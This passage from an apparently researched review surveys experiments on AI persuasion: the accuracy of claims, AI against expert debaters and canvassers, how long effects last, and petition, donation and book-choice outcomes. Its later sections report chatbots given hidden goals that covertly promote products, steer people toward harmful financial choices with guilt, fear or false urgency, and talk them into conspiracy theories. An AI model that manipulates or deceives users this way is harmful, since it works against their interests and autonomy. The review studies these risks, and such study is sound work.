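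The researchers could not tell why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. If so, they would be persuaded less by the content of the claims and more by their number, and the method would be less like rational persuasion than a list of facts makes it appear.

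### Accuracy

Across the three experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. Several changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share, but increasing model scale did not when post-training stayed the same.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.8 | higher |
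| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, the figures were 72% and 82%. This is probably because a model soon runs out of relevant facts it can state reliably, and then fills the remaining space with claims that are less reliable.

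Among models that developers had post-trained, accuracy did not rise reliably with size. In the second experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama. GPT-3.5, released more than two years before GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points more accurate. AISI's *Trends Report* lists scale among the factors that can make models less accurate, but its chart shows that larger models were more accurate when all received the same post-training.

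The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, training, instruction and use of personal data. They built a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They excluded each conversation from the data used to predict its effect, so that none was selected just because it had happened to go well. The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

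Conversations using the most persuasive combinations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one.

The false claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive, and look like a by-product of making many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be chance. This test was weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little. But the researchers also compared all the combinations in the study, and those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total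 number of claims.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues support the same conclusion. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Training that rewards only persuasion therefore does little to discourage false claims.

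Participants in those experiments could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The researchers conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the models.

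The fact-checking procedure scored claims one at a time, so a one-sided selection of true facts could be rated fully accurate. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of the *Science* study, warns about misleading omissions, which this procedure would not catch.

These findings concern chatbots that argue for one side. AISI's *Trends Report* also covers people who use chatbots to look up political information. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. In an AISI experiment, using a chatbot and searching the internet both increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount. AISI adds that other studies have found chatbots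 more harmful in this respect, and it treats the question as open.

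## Can models out-persuade skilled humans?

In experiments up to early 2025, language models were on average about as persuasive as people, though results conflicted. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for studies comparing the two. Of the 112 papers they found, seven met their standards, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The models' average lead over humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the invented bus example, the lead would be about half a point.

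The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the differences came from the model used, the format (conversation or single message), or the subject. No single factor explained the differences, but an analysis that combined all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that analysis, models did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversation than in single messages, and they did better on health than on politics.

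The combined analysis deserves little weight, though. The 12 comparisons cover only seven combinations of model family, format and subject, and the analysis fits six numbers to those seven, so a close match was almost guaranteed. It ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 and implies a large lead for GPT-4 in conversations about health, which none of the seven studies tested. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their close fit may come from having so few studies.

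The models in these studies are also old. Nine of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the average moved from a slight human lead to roughly zero. The later studies also made more use of conversation and personal information, so better models may not be the reason for the shift.

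### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models against people chosen for their skill. Their study first appeared in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and was revised in November. Three of its four experiments measured political views. Each persuadee rated one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, then chatted in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers instructed the six models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in AISI's earlier experiments.

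The *random laypeople* were 132 Prolific users who resembled the British population. They provided a baseline because earlier studies had mostly used ordinary online workers.

The *tournament winners* came from a separate contest in which 1,154 Prolific users held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. After each of four rounds, the researchers kept the people who seemed most persuasive. They invited roughly the top tenth to compete with the AI, and 87 took part.

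The 56 *elite debaters* had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had competed for about nine years on average. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the policies by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other groups then argued about the same ones. Later, 43 of the elite debaters returned as *coached debaters* after training against the AI.

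The *professional canvassers* were 19 people from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50.

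| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | Four days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Three weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
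| Coached debaters | £30 | The same, then 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, so the elite debaters were roughly two-thirds as persuasive and the random laypeople a little over a third. The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than the random laypeople, but they also had more practice and better pay, so their selection may not explain the whole difference.

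These averages could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. To check, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, with two estimates for each debater who returned. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's average of 13.9 points in those experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

The researchers' method makes outstanding persuaders look more ordinary because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average. This corrects for small samples: most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations, so a few people who were easy to persuade could make someone look much more skilled than they were. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as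 the AI. The data can't rule out that a rare human is more persuasive than these models, but they contain no evidence of one.

AI's lead was largest with the most sceptical audiences. It was 8.7 points among people whose first rating was lower than about three-quarters of the other participants' ratings, and 3.7 points among people whose first rating was higher than about three-quarters of them. Part of this difference is probably because people who started with higher ratings had less room to move up the scale. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

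### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In board games, people have become better players after exposure to AI that could beat them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether debaters could improve in the same way. The 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

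After coaching, the human persuaders wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, though that was only about 1.6 more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could be chance. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The starting figure of 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the 4.6 uses the AI's lower average over all three experiments. The 6.0 is the better starting point for judging the coaching, since the 4.1 also comes from a single experiment. On these figures, the debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of the narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1, and the rest is due to the AI scoring slightly lower the second time.

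Even the 1-point gain may be partly due to practice, because the debaters were arguing about the same policies again and the study had no comparison group of returning debaters who weren't coached. But eight hours of coaching is short compared with the years they had spent learning to debate, and longer training might achieve more.

The researchers also tested a slower AI that wrote shorter replies. In the first experiment, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. In the new test, some of the people being persuaded talked with an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

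Software could impose the delay, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

*day's target = (desired average − share of conversations completed × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)*

Suppose a model is halfway through its conversations and has averaged 60 words per message (an invented figure). Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. If it meets that target for the rest of the experiment, its final average will be 51.

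At this length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached champion debaters but still matched them, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was writing at roughly their pace, and the debaters were by then writing about ten words more per message. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version (2.8 to 5.5).

### Does the amount of information explain the lead?

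Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think AI's advantage comes mostly from how much information it can fit into a conversation. When they slowed the AI, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it became less persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier found a link between claims and persuasion, but the slowdown experiment is stronger evidence because it limited how much the AI could write.

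The persuadees' ratings of their conversation partners fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about 7 and 6 points. People also rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human. However, they gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have changed their minds may rate the arguments as stronger for that reason. The lower ratings could therefore partly result from the weaker persuasion.

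The researchers also used a regression to compare human and AI persuaders who made the same number of claims. In simplified form, it was:

*second rating = constant + b × first rating + d × log(claims) + h × human + other terms + noise*

Here *human* is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI, so *h* is the human-minus-AI difference after allowing for the number of claims. The logarithm makes every doubling count equally, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Without the slowed AI, *h* was −0.9 points (interval −3.0 to 1.1). Allowing for claims therefore removed most of AI's lead, although the interval includes a remaining lead of up to 3 points.

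With the slowed AI included, *h* was +1.4 (−0.1 to 3.0), which would put humans slightly ahead at the same number of claims. The coached debaters' figures suggest why. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive, as it should have been if only the number of claims mattered.

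The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them more skilfully. Alternatively, the 92-second wait may have hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to information, such as people losing interest. The debaters kept people waiting just as long, but perhaps a more human style held people's attention. These explanations can't be separated using this data, because the slowed AI differed in several ways at the same time: it wrote shorter messages, took longer to reply and made fewer claims.

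Separating the effects of delay and length would require an experiment that varied them independently. Having an AI wait 92 seconds before sending a 294-word message would show how much the delay matters. To test the effect of factual claims apart from length, researchers could compare two AIs that write equally long messages, one full of facts and the other mostly stories or opinions. They could also give human persuaders prepared passages to send, which would let them deliver much more information without typing faster.

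### How expert were the experts?

The experiment let the debaters and canvassers use only part of their expertise. Competitive debaters normally speak, and canvassers usually meet people in person, where they can hear hesitation or see someone losing interest. Here, both groups had to type. The elite debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Most people speak several times faster than that, so a written chat probably widens AI's advantage in how much information it can deliver.

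Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that people may do better in speech or face to face, especially in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, but they cite two studies that suggest the difference would be modest. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In the other, adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither study compared humans with AI, so the size of AI's lead in speech remains unknown.

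The chat software also handicapped the human persuaders. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A debater who had spent eight hours on research had to retype every statistic in each conversation. The researchers disabled pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, but they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans compared with settings where they can paste prepared answers.

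Two other possible handicaps seem not to have mattered. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results did not get worse. The people being persuaded also waited longer for a human partner than for an AI, but the researchers found that this did not change AI's lead.

The AI's instructions came from experiments that had compared many strategies on tens of thousands of people. The humans had to rely on their own judgement, and only the coached debaters saw the AI's instructions. This is a fair way to measure how persuasive AI can be with good instructions, but it doesn't show that an untuned chatbot would have beaten the debaters by as much.

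All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with. Outside experiments, people often take advice from a doctor, friend or colleague they have known for years, and a stranger with better arguments may influence them less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues agree that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

The persuadees were also paid to take part, so nobody had to win their attention first. A canvasser has to get passers-by to stop, and a salesperson has to decide whom to approach and when to call back. Experiments with willing listeners don't test these skills. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both accept AI's lead in experiments but doubt that it holds in ordinary life.

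The study also did not include salespeople, politicians, trial lawyers or diplomats. Fundraisers don't usually argue about government policy, which may be why the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. The fourth experiment gave canvassers a fairer chance. Canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for Save the Children asked for donations to that charity, but the AI still raised more.

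Comparing AI with material that campaigns prepare in advance avoids the problem of slow typing. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against standard campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. But an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, so this result doesn't show how the models would compare with a skilled campaigner in conversation.

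## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Experiments with petitions, donations and a choice of books show that a short conversation with a model can change what people do straight afterwards. A change in survey ratings may still not lead to a change in behaviour, because moving a slider takes little effort. The instructions that change opinions most are not the ones that produce the most action. Most of the effect on opinions fades within months.

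### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments in which British adults could sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The first had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and the second had 9,950 in March 2026. Some people took part in both, so the study had 14,779 different participants.

Each participant first rated their support for one of eight petitions and for the organisation behind it. About four in five then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Everyone could then sign by going to a separate page, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and clicking a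 button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on AISI's December 2026 research review, reports a rise from about 21% to about 40% in a study of 14,779 adults. That rise of about 19 points matches the second experiment, but 14,779 is the number of people in both experiments combined. The average over all responses in both experiments would be about 17 points.

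The second experiment used newer models, included two new petitions on prominent issues and tried more strategies for getting people to act. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because both experiments also included an instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.

These figures compare a persuasive conversation with no appeal at all, so they don't show how much more a model achieves than a leaflet or an ordinary request to sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues looked for other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But those experiments differed greatly from one another, so the comparison is rough.

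In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation raised donations by 8 pence on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants could later redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and those who had talked with the persuasive model were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation. These were side effects, since the model's task was to get petition signatures.

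### Why changing minds and prompting action differ

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the models and instructions that raised support for a petition most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. If people signed because a model had changed their opinion, the two effects should rise together.

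These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few combinations to compare. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the data don't rule out a moderate link, or even a strong one in the second experiment. The correlations also compare groups of people who talked with differently instructed models, so they don't show whether the individuals who signed were the ones who had changed their minds.

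The results for particular instructions are stronger evidence. In the first experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. But they raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the instruction to give facts changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the other strategies.

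Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Support for the petition rose more where people said they had learned more from the conversation, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The corresponding correlations for signing the petition were −0.15 and −0.16.

Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model had descriptions of all the other strategies and could choose among them. It rose by 21.2 points when the model asked people to plan when and how they would act, and by 20.6 when it led them through a series of small commitments towards a pledge. Every strategy raised signing, and the differences were modest, so getting people into a conversation at all may matter more than which strategy the model uses.

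One likely explanation is that the conversations affected supporters and non-supporters differently. They changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who did. A supporter of voting reform may have little left to learn about it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Political campaigners similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

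This limits what the earlier experiments on opinions can show. Making many factual claims seems effective at changing people's ratings, but a model that is good at this may not be the best at getting people to act. A test that measures only opinions could also miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree, including people who hold extreme views but have not acted on them.

### Raising money for Save the Children

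Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could raise more money than professional fundraisers. They compared Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in their earlier experiments, with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants chatted with Claude, a canvasser or, in the control group, a model discussing a neutral subject. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves.

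| | Increase in average donation over the control group (pence) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Difference between AI and canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average donation among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher.

The widely quoted ratio between the two effects, more than three to one, is far less certain than the difference, partly because the control group had only 341 people, compared with 1,528 for AI and 1,019 for the canvassers. Both effects are measured from the control group's average, so if that average was too high or too low by chance, both are wrong by the same amount. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels this error, but dividing one by the other does not. The table shows what would follow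 from an error of 4 pence, which is an invented figure but one that chance could plausibly produce in a group of this size.

| Control group's average donation | Corrected AI effect | Corrected canvasser effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pence too high | 25.3 | 10.6 | 14.7 | 2.4 |
| Correct | 21.3 | 6.6 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 pence too low | 17.3 | 2.6 | 14.7 | 6.7 |

Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, accounts for this shared error and gives a range of about 2.1 to 11.5 when applied to the published intervals. The experiment clearly shows that AI raised more money and gives a fairly precise estimate of how much more per person, but the true ratio could easily be two or ten rather than three.

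The stakes were also low, since participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received and could lose at most £1. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the results may differ for large or regular donations.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book, which they would receive after the experiment, from a real Kindle catalogue. Software had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

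Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under one of four conditions. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

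| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

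The chat format itself made little difference. The large increase came when the model was told to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Based on the standard errors, the effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

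Hiding the promotion made it less effective. When the persuasive chatbot was not told to hide its aim, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book was about 41 percentage points above chance. When it was told to, the increase was about half as large, but only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% without the instruction. A company that promoted products secretly would therefore lose some sales, but its customers would be less likely to notice the promotion.

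Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot created real conviction, because people it had steered valued their books as much as others did. But most people in every condition took the dollar, and nearly everyone in a pilot accepted $2. Many participants probably only weakly preferred one book over another, which would have made them easy to steer. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between similar products, but not that it can make people buy more.

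The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points after a persuasive chat and by 1.2 points after a search, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

### How long changed opinions last

In two of AISI's studies, researchers contacted participants again to see whether their opinions had changed back. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did so one month after conversations with GPT-4o, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did so in September 2026, five to ten months after their experiments on political issues.

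| Persuasion | Time since | Effect at first (points) | Effect later (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten policies | 1 month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, 697 other positions | 1 month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| GPT-4o written message, ten policies | 1 month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| AI conversation, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human conversation, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (may be zero) | 5% |

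Conversation started almost 3 points ahead of a written message but lost nearly all of that advantage within a month. The later effects were 3.2 points for conversation and 3.0 for the written message, though both are uncertain enough that conversation could still have been a point or so ahead. Even so, the immediate scores overstate how much a campaign would gain in the long run by replacing written messages with chatbots.

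The longer follow-up reached 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original persuadees. The 95% interval for AI's remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, and AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had thought AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. They found no sign of this. But the estimates of how much of each effect remained are too uncertain to show that AI's effect lasts longer in proportion to its original size.

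The effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of it disappeared every month, a 12.9-point effect would fall to about 0.1 points after five months. But 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, so a small part of the change seems to last much longer. This comparison combines two studies with different models and issues, so it is only a rough guide to the rate.

Other studies disagree about how well the effects last over the first few weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the effect was gone a week later. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, those who had an AI dialogue became more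 open to being wrong, by their own ratings, than those in a control group. The difference was just as large after 14 days, but the uncertainty interval for the change over those two weeks was wide enough to include a loss of about half the effect.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found an effect after two weeks, slightly larger than the immediate one. But that result comes from about 45 people and is barely statistically significant. These studies measured different things from AISI's, and two weeks is too short to show whether an effect will last for months.

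### What a small lasting effect does and does not rule out

Given the September follow-up, one conversation of this kind is unlikely to have a large average effect on political opinions several months later. A few people could still have changed their opinions a lot, since an average of 1.9 points could come from about 4% of people moving by 50 points and the rest not moving.

A short-lived effect can also have permanent consequences. Someone who signs a petition, sends money or gives away a password can't undo it by changing their mind a month later. For decisions like these, the immediate effect matters most. Duration matters more when people act later, as when a voter talks with a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn.

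About four and a half months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the participants in their donation experiment a new £1 bonus. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave to Save the Children. But if the effect on giving had faded to 14% of its original size, as the effect on opinions did, only about 3 pence would have been left. The original experiment could measure AI's effect only to within about 5 pence either way, and the follow-up could hardly have been more precise with the same people. The follow-up therefore rules out a large lasting effect on giving, but not one that faded as much as the effect on opinions.

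Repeated conversations could sustain or increase an effect. Suppose each conversation raises agreement by 9 points and 40% of the total effect remains a month later. If someone had one conversation a month, their agreement would be 9 points above its starting level after the first, 12.6 after the second and 14.0 after the third, and would level off at 15. By then, the effect would fall to about 6 points before each new conversation. This calculation assumes every conversation works as well as the first, which is generous because the model would eventually run out of new arguments.

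There is little evidence on whether this happens. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued for one side when people discussed universal basic income with it. Only 44% of the participants assigned to that chatbot had such a conversation, and the average was 1.2 per person over the eight weeks, so the experiment hardly tested repetition. The researchers planned a second follow-up to see whether any effect lasted, but did not carry it out.

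## What is known about manipulation, as distinct from open persuasion?

A chatbot with a hidden goal can steer people's choices when they are already discussing those choices with it. There is much less evidence that manipulative techniques add to the persuasive effect of ordinary argument. An eight-week experiment on covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use found almost no effect.

AISI's experiments on political opinions provide little evidence about manipulation. The researchers told models not to reveal that they wanted to persuade, but anyone who hears nine minutes of arguments for one policy can probably tell. An experiment shows manipulation only if it uses a covert or exploitative method on people and changes their beliefs or choices. Ideally, a comparison group hears only honest arguments for the same side, so that researchers can measure how much the manipulation adds. Other studies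 measure only an ingredient of manipulation, such as how attached a person is to a chatbot or whether a chatbot will claim to be human.

### Chatbots with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot or a manipulative one. The participants faced financial and emotional decisions with both good and harmful options. Those given a manipulative chatbot were significantly more likely to move towards the harmful options and away from the best one.

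This is evidence of manipulation itself, because the chatbots worked against the interests of the people they talked to. But the study is small. If each of two groups had 80 people (an invented figure), the estimated difference in percentages between them could be off by about 15 points either way. The researchers also excluded people whose physical or mental health made them vulnerable to distress. That was the ethical choice, but it means the results don't show how the people most at risk would respond.

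Akbulut and colleagues ran nine larger studies with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the financial task, participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the decision with the model for at least five exchanges, and then divided the money again. The model secretly promoted one of the funds. Afterwards, participants could stake a £1 bonus on their chosen strategy. The health task offered two fictional food supplements, one of which worked faster but had more side effects. The policy task ended with a petition and a request for a donation.

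The model received either explicit instructions to use particular manipulative techniques or milder instructions that gave it only the hidden goal and prohibited deception. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under the explicit instructions and in 8.8% under the milder ones.

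The model had a hidden goal in both versions, so comparing them shows what the techniques add. In the policy task, it used the techniques more than three times as often under the explicit instructions, yet people's beliefs and actions did not differ significantly. In each of the other tasks, the explicit instructions made a difference on one measure. They strengthened more people's existing preferences in finance and led more people to switch sides in health. The comparison may understate what the techniques can do, because the model also gave manipulative replies under the milder instructions.

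Both versions generally did better than the one-sided information cards that the control group read, especially in finance. The exception was health, where the milder version strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. The cards may have been more convincing in that task because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training.

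People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where the model maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings, and less often where it appealed to guilt or fear. But the model may have turned to guilt and fear when someone was already resisting, in which case these appeals didn't cause the failure. The researchers tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links they found are probably due to chance.

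Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results were usually similar. In the health and policy tasks, Indian participants were more willing to take action even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often.

### Talking people into false beliefs

A chatbot can also manipulate people by deceiving them about facts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A version without its usual safeguards increased belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects.

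Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. This suggests that much of its effect came from deceiving people with false or misleading claims. In AISI's political experiments, by contrast, inaccurate claims did not seem to make models more persuasive. The difference may be due to the subject, since a model can find plenty of true arguments for or against a higher minimum wage but few facts that support a false conspiracy theory.

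A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Other research shows that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* combined nine trials and found that belief fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when users mostly choose what to talk about, rather than researchers choosing for them as in the experiments above. They built a chatbot service that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks, paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

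In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or household budgets. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

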